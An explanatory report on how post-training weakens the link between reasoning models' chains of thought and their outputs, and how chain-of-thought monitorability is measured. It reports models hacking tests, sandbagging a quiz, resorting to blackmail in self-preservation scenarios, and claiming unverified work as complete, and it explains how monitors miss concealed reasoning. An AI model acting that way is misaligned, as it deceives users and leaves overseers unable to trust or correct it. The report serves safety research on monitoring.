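# How post-training can weaken the link between a model's chain of thought and its outputs

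## Reasoning models, post-training and why people read the reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it produces an output such as an answer, a piece of code or a call to a software tool. AI developers read chains of thought, mostly with the help of other AI models, to catch a model that is cheating, deceiving a user or doing something nobody authorised. This only works while the written reasoning carries information about what the model goes on to do. Developers shape the reasoning and the output together in post-training, which is all the training after a model's first long pass over a large body of text. Some kinds of post-training can unintentionally weaken the link between the two.

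### From prompt to output

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning model works in the same way, except that its output has two parts. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a typical arrangement from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which the prompt asks for a reasoning process inside one pair of tags and then an answer inside another.

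The model writes its reasoning before its answer, so every token of the answer depends on the reasoning as well as the prompt, and the model can use the reasoning like scratch paper. Guo and colleagues show a chain in which an early version of the model squares both sides of an equation, gets an awkward fourth-degree polynomial, writes "wait" three times and starts again. As training went on, the chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

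### The stages of post-training

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says that a base model "does not answer you. It continues you." Given a question, it may well produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the web.

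Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. For a reasoning model, these responses can include worked reasoning, so SFT already shapes some of the style of the model's chain of thought.

In preference training, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and people say which they prefer. In the standard version, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, then trains the language model to score well with it. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from a reference copy of itself. An AI judge can replace the people, which is much cheaper, but its judgments may reflect its own biases.

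Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the training stage that produced reasoning models. The model attempts a task and a program checks the result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against its tests, so no one has to supply an example of good reasoning.

All these forms of reinforcement learning need a grader, the model or program that gives the score used as the reward. The grader can be a set of unit tests, a reward model, or a language model with a marking scheme. The choice of grader matters. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek's developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

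Developers mix and repeat these stages. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. For R1, the team started with a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, had the resulting model generate many responses, and fine-tuned on the best of them together with other material. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts that combined set at about 800,000 samples. A final round of reinforcement learning added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a different order for a small model: fine-tuning, then three stages of reinforcement learning almost entirely on checkable problems, then a fourth for chat and style. By the time a model reaches users, several different graders have therefore shaped its reasoning, including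 some whose developers were thinking only about the answers.

### How a reward for the answer changes the reasoning

Training with a grader that checks only the final answer can still change the reasoning, because the training update applies to the whole generated sequence. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) notes in setting out the method that this sequence may contain both the reasoning and the final answer, while the reward typically depends on whether the final answer is correct.

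Suppose the model makes four attempts at the question "What is 17 × 24?" DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same prompt with each other. It calculates each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5 in this example.

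| Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 17 × 25 = 425, take away 17, leaves 408 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, total 398 | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| 24 × 10 = 240, 24 × 7 = 148, total 388 | 388 | 0 | −1 |

Write x for the prompt, z for the chain of thought, o for the output and A for the advantage, and let π stand for the probability the model gives to a piece of text. Leaving out some safeguards that practical implementations add, the update for each attempt changes the model's weights so as to increase

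A × [ log π(z | x) + log π(o | x, z) ]

The first term in the brackets covers the reasoning tokens and the second covers the answer tokens. The grader scored only o, but A multiplies both terms. So the update also changes the reasoning, making "take away 17" more likely and "17 × 4 = 58" less likely.

The method is crude. The third attempt's "17 × 20 = 340" is correct, but the update makes it less likely, along with the slip that follows it. (The first attempt makes the same line more likely, and over many thousands of samples such accidents tend to cancel.) A more important problem for anyone who hopes to read the reasoning is that a fifth attempt could make a mistake halfway through, still end with 408, and earn the full reward. Outcome rewards favour reasoning that tends to come before right answers, but they don't depend on whether the answer follows from what the model wrote.

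If the grader also reads z, the reward acts on the reasoning directly. DeepSeek used two mild forms of this. Part of R1-Zero's reward checked that the reasoning was inside its tags but did not constrain the content. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, so for R1 the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which does affect what the model writes when it reasons.

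### What developers use the reasoning for

A monitor is a person or a model that reads a chain of thought to detect or predict unwanted behaviour. Unlike a grader, whose score goes back into training, a monitor sends its warning to a person or system that can step in. The same model with the same instructions could do either job. Most monitors today are AI models, because agents produce far more text than people can read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a typical setup in which one frontier agent watches another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. When a monitor flags something, the developer's system can block the action, substitute a safer one or pass the case on for more careful review.

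The reasoning is worth reading because actions alone are often ambiguous. A bank transfer can look the same whether the user or a malicious web page requested it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the model's reasoning contained the line "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which shows that a web page had hijacked the agent. Other models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. Researchers have also found early signs in chains of thought that a model was only pretending to have the goals its developers wanted, and have discovered flaws in tests, including cases where a model recognised that it was being tested.

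OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought worked better than reading actions and outputs alone in almost every setting the company tried. OpenAI now relies on this quite heavily. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal system for detecting misalignment, which includes a model-based reviewer, probes on the model's internal activations and an agent that investigates. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability (roughly, how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing) a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

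### Why outcome rewards looked safe

Before reasoning models, people got chains of thought by asking a chat model to think step by step. Korbak and colleagues point out that such text is ordinary output. Training had pushed it to look helpful and harmless, so finding nothing suspicious in it was only weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes seemed likely to produce more revealing chains of thought. If the reward depends only on the output, a model loses nothing by writing a bad plan in its reasoning. A coding model can write out a plan to cheat on the tests and, if the tests pass, get the same reward as if it had left the plan out. Training on outputs may teach the model to keep such plans out of its answers, but it gives no direct reason to keep them out of the reasoning. OpenAI compares the chain of thought to private thinking, which isn't punished.

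Training also favours reasoning that helps. As the multiplication example shows, lines that lead to right answers become more likely, so the chain of thought is likely to contain working that matters to the answer. The architecture of the models gives another reason to expect this on hard problems. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, networks that pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in a high layer can return to a low layer for further processing only if the model writes a token and then reads it back. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. Pretraining on human text also strongly disposes models to use words roughly as people do, so a human can usually follow the steps.

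Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model can complete only by reasoning in writing from easier tasks where it merely tends to reason that way. The first kind gives monitoring a firmer basis, because training can change a tendency while leaving the model able to do the task. But even when a model has to write its reasoning down, the text only has to serve as working memory and could leave out anything incriminating. It is also unclear whether the worst actions always require much reasoning.

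The argument from usefulness also has a gap. A model that cheats by copying expected test results into its code may need to work out those results, but it doesn't need to say that this is cheating, which would be the most useful statement for a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as one of transfer. Training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a high-reward output, and a monitor later uses it to predict some property of that output. The first task sometimes preserves what the second requires, but this isn't guaranteed.

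### The warning of July 2025

Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July 2025, with 41 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and a number of universities and research groups. It called chain-of-thought monitoring a new opportunity for safety and, in the same title, a fragile one. It gave four reasons why the opportunity might not last:

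- Much larger amounts of reinforcement learning on outcomes could let the reasoning drift away from readable English, since human-written or human-judged text would supply less and less of the training signal.
- Developers might train the chain of thought directly, to make it shorter, say, or tidier or less offensive, and so make it a poorer record of how the model reaches its decisions.
- Pressure could arrive indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so training the output to look good may change the reasoning as well. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it colour their scores. And if developers keep using a monitor to find and repair exploitable training tasks, then over many training runs they may end up selecting for models whose exploits the monitor misses.
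- New architectures might carry out long reasoning in internal activations, with no need for words.

The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. The paper does not call for an absolute ban on training the reasoning directly, because rewarding good reasoning steps might improve safety by more than the lost visibility reduces it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the large AI companies' industry association, also leaves that option open, but warns that technical and commercial pressures could end visibility into models' reasoning.

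### Three routes to a weaker link

By October 2026, researchers had run enough experiments to be more specific. Anwar and colleagues name three training processes that can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and what it does.

Compression means training a model to produce shorter reasoning. A developer pays for every token a model generates, and a chain of thought can be far longer than the answer. Rewarding shorter reasoning saves money, but the model may learn to leave out steps that a monitor needs.

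Optimisation against a monitor happens when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward. The model can then raise its score by behaving better, or by behaving as before and writing reasoning that the monitor does not flag. A developer may train a model this way on purpose, hoping for better behaviour, or by mistake, by giving a grader text it should not have received.

The last and least obvious process is out-of-context generalisation from synthetic documents. The model trains on generated articles or memos that state as fact that someone monitors its reasoning, and describe what follows if the monitor finds something. The documents contain no examples of disguised reasoning and no reward depends on the chain of thought, yet the model's reasoning can change afterwards as though it had used the information. The position paper had raised the question of whether models that know about monitoring,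 from training or from a prompt, would become harder to monitor.

Ordinary post-training here means training that a developer does for cost, quality or safety, with no aim of hiding anything. DeepSeek's language reward is an example, because its developers wanted reasoning that people could read. Other examples are a penalty on long answers and a grader that marks down reasoning for sounding dangerous. Much of the experimental evidence, however, comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. Experiments on model organisms can establish that a form of training can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its outputs, but finding out how often and how much this happens in commercial training requires evidence from commercial models.

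## What it means for reasoning and output to be linked

A model's chain of thought is coupled to its output to the extent that reading the reasoning helps someone predict the output, beyond what they could have predicted from the prompt. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measure this as conditional mutual information:

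I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and O is the output. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. H(O | X) is the uncertainty about the output for someone who has read only the prompt, and H(O | X, Z) is the uncertainty for someone who has also read the chain of thought. The difference between them is how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output.

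### A two-by-two example

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues build a toy example in which a coding model can either solve a problem properly or hack the tests. They sort each run by whether the reasoning mentions a hack and whether the code contains one, which gives four cells. The table shows the coupling for five ways of distributing the runs across these cells.

| Pattern | No mention, honest code | No mention, hack | Mention, honest code | Mention, hack | Coupling |
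|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 bits |
| Always matches | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 bit |
| Usually matches | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | about 0.28 bits |
| Always reversed | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Always a concealed hack | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |

When the reasoning usually matches the code, the code still hacks in half of all runs, so someone who has seen only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will hack. A mention of hacking in the reasoning raises the chance of a hack to 80%, and no mention lowers it to 20%. An 80/20 split has an entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits, so reading the reasoning removes about 0.28 bits of uncertainty. That looks low given that the reader can now guess correctly 80% of the time, up from 50%.

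Coupling alone doesn't make a model easy to monitor. If the pattern is always reversed, the model mentions hacking before it writes honest code and doesn't mention it before a hack. The reasoning predicts the code perfectly, so the coupling is still the full bit, but the reasoning would mislead anyone who read it literally. A model that hacks every time and never mentions it has zero coupling, because its output never varies and there is no uncertainty for the reasoning to reduce.

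A model would also get zero if it always wrote honest code, or if it needed its written working to multiply 17 by 24 but always reached 408. The definition compares the monitor with someone who already knows how often the model shows each behavior on this prompt, which real monitors rarely know.

Nobody can draw up such a table for real code, where almost every output is different. Anwar and colleagues instead sample several chains of thought for the same prompt. They take the output that followed one of them, calculate how probable the model finds it after that chain, and divide by its average probability after all the sampled chains. The logarithm of this ratio, adjusted for the length of the output, is their estimate. If the other chains would have led to the same output just as readily, the estimate is zero. (The same quantity can serve as a training reward.)

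### From coupling to monitoring

A monitor usually needs to know one property of the output, such as whether the code hacks the tests. Call that property Y. When Y depends only on the prompt and the output, Anwar and colleagues show that coupling splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

I(Y; Z | X) measures what the reasoning reveals about the property, and the other term measures everything else it reveals about the output, such as which algorithm the code uses. A long, detailed chain of thought may therefore be closely coupled to the code and still contain nothing about hacking. Some coupling is necessary for the reasoning to help an ideal monitor, but it isn't sufficient.

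Anwar and colleagues also prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)), with the information measured in nats, not bits. In the "usually matches" pattern, the bound is 62 percentage points, while the actual gain is 30, from 50% to 80%. The bound is therefore loose, and it is most useful when the information is close to zero.

Real monitors do worse than ideal ones for two reasons. The first, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap, is that the monitor fails to predict from the reasoning what the model will do. The reversed pattern produces a large gap until someone notices the reversal, and a private code would do the same. The second, elicitation error, is that the monitor misjudges the property even with full knowledge of the output, perhaps because a plausible excuse distracts it. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation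 error to matter more at present, since language models still have limited ability to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

### Faithfulness, legibility, coverage and controllability

Faithfulness is a stricter standard. A fully faithful chain of thought would accurately report the whole computation behind the output. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. The omission makes the reasoning less than fully faithful, but a monitor that already knows that 2 × 2 = 4 loses no information. They add that faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text.

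Researchers can only partially test this link. In one common test, they insert a hint into the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model follows the hint without mentioning it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

Legibility and coverage are properties of the text that a judge can score directly. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask a language model to rate each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether an unaided person could follow the reasoning in the language of the prompt. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same output. Their instructions to the judge include worked examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, where the model's final answer is 5:

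| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The full calculation from Pythagoras's theorem | 4 | 4 |
| The same calculation in German, for an English prompt | 0 | 4 |
| Only the step √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| The full calculation, then a switch to an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last example gets full marks even though its reasoning ends on the wrong number, because Emmons and colleagues test whether a reader can find the necessary reasoning in the text. They leave its consistency with the answer to other tests. They score only correct answers to hard problems, since a model may not need to write out its reasoning for an easy problem, and a confused model tends to write confusing text.

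Researchers checked the judge by encoding some chains of thought and deleting steps from others, and the scores fell as they should have. Five reasoning models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored above 97% of the maximum for legibility and above 95% for coverage.

High legibility is weak evidence of high coverage. In one coding experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for passing visible tests. After training, its chain of thought scored a perfect 4.0 for legibility and 0.81 for coverage, meaning it was easy to read but left out most of the reasoning that led to the code.

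Controllability is a model's ability to change its reasoning when told to. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, describes a test of this called CoT-Control. The test pairs more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions such as reasoning only in lowercase or avoiding certain relevant words. OpenAI considers a low score reassuring because a model that can't follow such instructions may also struggle to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. But a model with high controllability may still reason openly. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of instruction and the monitoring task.

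### Scoring a monitor

The most direct way to measure monitorability is to give a monitor some chains of thought and count its mistakes. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad runs that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags. OpenAI combines them in a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but scores zero. A monitor that tosses a coin scores 0.25, the random-monitor baseline in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper that introduced these tests. In the two-by-two example, a monitor that takes every mention of hacking literally scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when the reasoning usually matches the code. The same monitor scores zero when the pattern is always reversed, even though the coupling is a full bit.

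*CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post, explains why OpenAI prefers g-mean² to the more familiar F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 changes with how often the model misbehaves. For example, if a monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate checks 1,000 attempts and 500 are hacks, its F1 is 0.84. If only 50 are hacks, F1 drops to 0.43 because false alarms outnumber correct ones. The monitor distinguishes hacks from other attempts equally well in both cases, and its g-mean² stays at 0.72. Training often changes how frequently a model misbehaves, so a before-and-after comparison needs a metric that doesn't change for that reason alone.

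OpenAI's evaluations come in three types. Outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether a coding agent will damage a user's files. Process tests check for the steps a task requires, such as the lemmas in a proof. In intervention tests, evaluators run each problem with and without an added influence, often a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the influence affected the result. Other developers have used the public version of the tests, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it to compare Beam with another model of similar size.

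Chance can easily distort the results of intervention tests. Guan and colleagues sample each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and originally kept every problem on which the hint seemed to increase the target behaviour. A hint that does nothing will still seem to increase that behaviour about half the time, and the monitor is then penalised for missing an influence that wasn't there.

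This happened during one of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. On a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability appeared to collapse late in training. The researchers read the samples and found that many of the wrong answers had nothing to do with the hint. They now use 60% of the samples to choose the problems and the other 40% to calculate the score. This rule left too few usable problems late in the run to report a result. Evidence that training has damaged a model's reasoning needs to be checked in this way.

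*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that evaluators can measure how much a hint raises the rate of some behaviour, but they generally can't identify which answers it caused. This is true even with unlimited samples, because some of the runs that followed the hint would have ended the same way without it.

### Finding the steps that change the answer

Judges and monitors read a model's chain of thought, but that text may have had little effect on the model. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, test this by cutting off a chain of thought at successive points. From each point, they let the model finish 50 times and count how often it reaches its original answer. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that including it changes this share by more than ten percentage points.

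One geometry solution contained two very similar expressions of doubt. One was about a possible error in the problem setup, and the chance of the model reaching its final answer stayed the same. The other was about the coordinates of a single point. The model then found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of all steps in the main test, which used a small model called Qwen3-1.7B with its extended reasoning switched off. Language models asked to identify these steps did poorly, and special training helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better trained judges rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in wrong answers, compared with 8–16% in correct ones. These results come from small models doing mathematics, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, but they are a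 reason to doubt that anyone can identify the consequential steps by reading.

Du and colleagues also used the method on the hint test, with extended reasoning on. They gave the model 100 ethical dilemmas, and 58% of its chains of thought contained at least one consequential step. When they added a hint about the answer, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The answer was nearly settled before the reasoning began, so even a chain of thought that openly mentioned the hint might not have influenced it.

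A step that makes no difference under resampling may still be necessary, because the model can write a new version of whatever the researchers cut. If it always does, the method will measure no effect from the original step. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a logic problem that a strong model solves from any starting point. Their method therefore shows whether a particular piece of text changed the outcome, but it can't show that the model could have managed without reasoning.

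The same approach can test whether the motives a model writes down affect what it does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled scenarios in which models resort to blackmail and found that sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether the models blackmailed anyone. A monitor that flagged those sentences might correctly predict the blackmail but misidentify its cause.

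### Why training might not preserve what a monitor needs

Anwar and colleagues describe a transfer problem in which training shapes the reasoning for reward and a monitor uses it for something else. The problem rests on two further premises: the monitor can succeed only if the reasoning contains the information it needs in a form it can read, and the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning contains that information. Monitoring may still succeed even if both are true. Anwar and colleagues draw a comparison with a study of 26 visual tasks, which found that what a network learned for one task helped a great deal with some of the others and very little with the rest. They think the mixed record of chain-of-thought monitoring has the same explanation.

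The premise about the reward is easier to dispute. When a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, a model that omitted its reasoning would lose the reward, so the reward depends on what the text contains. This argument fits the near-perfect coverage scores that Emmons and colleagues report on hard benchmarks. It also fits Du and colleagues' finding that chains of thought almost always contained a consequential step for competition problems, but less often for easier ones.

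But a model only needs to write down the reasoning steps it can't do internally. Suppose a model wants a user to give it control of their computer and needs a cover story that will survive questions. It may have to plan the story in writing, but it doesn't have to write that the story is false or why it wants control. Models often do write such things, but only out of habit, which training can change. The premise about the reward therefore fails for calculations and plans too long for the model to carry out internally, but holds for much of what would be most useful for monitoring, such as motives, the influence of a hint, or an admission that the work isn't finished. A more capable model may also not need to write down what a weaker one did.

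A model's written reasoning can become more explicit in some ways and less explicit in others from one release to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol described the deletions it was planning more explicitly than GPT-5.5 had, which made destructive behaviour easier to catch. But when a user suggested an answer to a question of moral judgment, GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to write that the suggestion had influenced it. Averaged over all the tests, the two models were about equally monitorable. We can't tell from this comparison which part of the training produced either change.

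### Missing steps, contradictions and rationalisations

The link between reasoning and output can break in several ways. The reasoning may omit something the output depended on, the output may contradict the reasoning's conclusion, or the reasoning may be a rationalisation, a coherent case for the output that isn't why the model produced it.

A coverage score should detect missing steps but can fail to detect contradictions, as the triangle example shows. Readers can find contradictions by comparing the reasoning with the output. Rationalisations are the hardest to detect by reading. They can score perfectly on legibility and coverage, and can even raise the mutual information, because a justification written for an answer helps predict that answer. Detecting one usually requires an experiment, such as removing a hint and seeing whether the answer changes.

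Published cases don't always fit neatly into one category. Anwar and colleagues collect several, including a transcript from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. On a competition mathematics problem, the model derived the fraction 27903/32768 and then had to add its numerator and denominator. It wrote 27903 + 32768 = 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 was the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic says this suggests that the model had memorised the answer. If so, the reasoning omits the real source of the answer and gives a false sum in place of a derivation. A monitor that only compared the final line of the reasoning with the answer would detect no problem, because the two agree, but one that checked the addition would detect the error.

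During training, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out several times that an answer was 24, noticed that it kept writing 48, and finally gave 48, the answer that training rewarded. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and saw it often when a training problem had the wrong answer attached, but rarely in ordinary pilot use. The output contradicted the model's own calculation, but a monitor could have predicted it from the reasoning, where the model kept writing 48.

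In a test of OpenAI's o3 model after training meant to reduce scheming, the model's reasoning gave less warning of what it would submit. The model calculated all ten quiz answers correctly in its reasoning, but then submitted only five of them and changed two to be wrong.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol coding tasks that it couldn't complete because the tools it needed were unavailable. In the cases that the monitor missed, the model recognised the problem in its reasoning, but often treated it as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to be open about it. Its final response could then present unverified work as complete. This contradicted the reasoning when the model had planned to be open. In the other cases, the reasoning didn't include the decision to claim success. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes, which is no more honest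 towards the user but much easier to monitor.

A model can produce a false output even when its reasoning is transparent. OpenAI's internal monitoring caught GPT-5.6 Sol editing a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although the model knew it hadn't, according to the monitor's summary.

The clearest candidate for rationalisation comes from medical questions in which a patient proposes a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the patient's view but presented its own conclusion as if it rested only on the clinical evidence, even when the patient's view had influenced it. GPT-5.6 Sol more often openly connected its conclusion to the patient's view, and the monitor's recall rose.

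OpenAI also tests whether models promise to keep working after a conversation ends, which they cannot do. GPT-5.6 Sol made such promises much less often than GPT-5.5. When it did make them, it had often planned in its reasoning not to, and the monitorability score on this test fell. But each of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on this test is based on only two to five promises, too few to show that the link between its reasoning and its output had weakened.

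## Training for shorter reasoning

Training a model to reason more briefly, called compression, saves developers money and shortens the wait for users. An early documented example is Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi Team (2025) compared the lengths of several attempts at the same problem. The shortest attempt earned a bonus of 0.5 if it was correct, the longest lost 0.5, and the rest scored in between. A wrong answer could lose points for being long but couldn't gain any for being short. The team multiplied this length score by a weight and added it to the reward for correctness.

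DeepSeek has trained several recent models under pressure to keep their reasoning short. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the company tightened token limits when training the standard version of the model, to reduce running costs and delays. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty during reinforcement learning. Customers of the later V4.1-Flash can also choose between three levels, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy on hard tasks rises with effort, most steeply at the lower end. The amount of reasoning available to a monitor therefore depends partly on how much the customer wants to spend.

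### Penalising correct answers for their length

A single penalty for all problems can discourage reasoning that the model needs for the hard ones. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, therefore penalise length only on problems that the model already solves reliably. The model makes several attempts at a problem. If all of them are correct, each attempt receives

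reward = correctness − clip[(length − median) / (maximum − median)]

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The median and maximum refer to the lengths of the attempts in the group, and "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. If any attempt is wrong, the reward is just correctness, with no length penalty. Length means the whole response, including the final answer, so moving reasoning into the answer doesn't avoid the penalty.

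Suppose five correct attempts use 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. The median is 600 and the maximum is 1,000, so the 800-token attempt loses (800 − 600) / (1,000 − 600) = 0.5. The last column of the table gives each attempt's advantage under GRPO, calculated as in the earlier multiplication example.

| Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 400 | 1 | +0.75 |
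| 600 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 800 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −1.75 |

Without the penalty, all five attempts would receive a reward of 1, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from this problem. The penalty makes the update depend entirely on length. The two longest solutions become less likely, although both are correct, whatever the extra tokens were for. The 800-token attempt might be long because the model checked the same sum three times, or because it wrote down that a hint in the prompt had influenced it.

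The 200-token attempt earns no more than the 600-token one, but the pressure to shorten continues. As long attempts become rarer, the median falls, and a 600-token attempt may soon be above it. Li and colleagues found that whenever they continued training for long enough, accuracy eventually collapsed, and the model gave wrong answers immediately with no reasoning. They think a loophole in the penalty caused this. A problem on which every attempt fails carries no length penalty, so failing quickly can be better for the model than a long correct answer. They recommend stopping training as soon as accuracy begins a sustained decline.

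When they stopped in time, the method worked well. They trained MiMo-7B-RL, a small reasoning model from Xiaomi, on mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points when its responses were 18.8% shorter, and by 2.7 points when they were 37.5% shorter. Although the training included only mathematics, the model's responses to coding and general-knowledge questions also became about a third shorter. With a larger model working as a coding agent, the same method cut average token use per task from 105,000 to 34,200, while the share of tasks solved fell from 72.1% to 70.3%.

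Compression also changed one model's writing style. Full sentences shrank to fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd", and the model used the word "but" less often. The style largely returned to normal when Li and colleagues went back to rewarding only correctness.

### What compression did to GPT-OSS-120B

Li and colleagues measured accuracy and length. In an October 2026 experiment, Anwar and colleagues used the same penalty to find out how it affects the content of the reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published, for 200 steps on GPQA-main, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then tested it on GPQA-Diamond, 198 hard questions from the same collection. Outside that collection, they tested it on 60 AIME problems and on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering 14 subjects.

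The model answered each question four times. A language model rated every chain of thought for legibility and coverage, using the 0–4 scales from Emmons and colleagues. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings. Unlike g-mean², it rates the text without testing whether a monitor can catch anything. Each cell below gives the value before compression and after 200 steps.

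| | GPQA-Diamond | AIME | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in tokens | 881 → 261 | 2,646 → 1,255 | 258 → 89 |
| Coverage | 3.670 → 3.235 | 3.783 → 3.413 | 3.927 → 3.793 |
| Monitorability | 3.794 → 3.480 | 3.869 → 3.628 | 3.958 → 3.872 |
| Monitorability, worst of four | 3.639 → 3.141 | 3.766 → 3.377 | 3.907 → 3.747 |
| Accuracy | 50.4% → 44.3% | 77.9% → 58.8% | 78.6% → 75.5% |

The scores fell on all three benchmarks, although the model had trained only on science questions. The average in the "worst of four" row, which counts only the lowest-scoring chain for each question, fell further than the ordinary average. This matters for safety because a good average can hide a few uninformative chains, and the model might misbehave in one of them.

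Monitorability also fell more per token removed as training went on. On GPQA-Diamond, the first 100 steps cut the median chain by 514 tokens and lowered monitorability by 0.177. The next 100 steps cut only 106 more tokens but lowered monitorability by another 0.137. AIME and MMLU-Pro show the same pattern. One would expect this if training first removed repetition and padding, then material that a reader needed.

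Compression may also have made the model better at controlling its reasoning. On the GPQA part of the CoT-Control test, the share of instructions the model followed rose from 3.17% to 9.05%. Some of this rise comes from length alone, because a shorter chain is less likely to break a rule such as avoiding a certain word. Anwar and colleagues correct for this using a relationship from earlier research, in which compliance is roughly proportional to length to the power −0.368. Corrected compliance was 6.51% after 100 steps and 6.07% after 200, about twice the original 3.17%.

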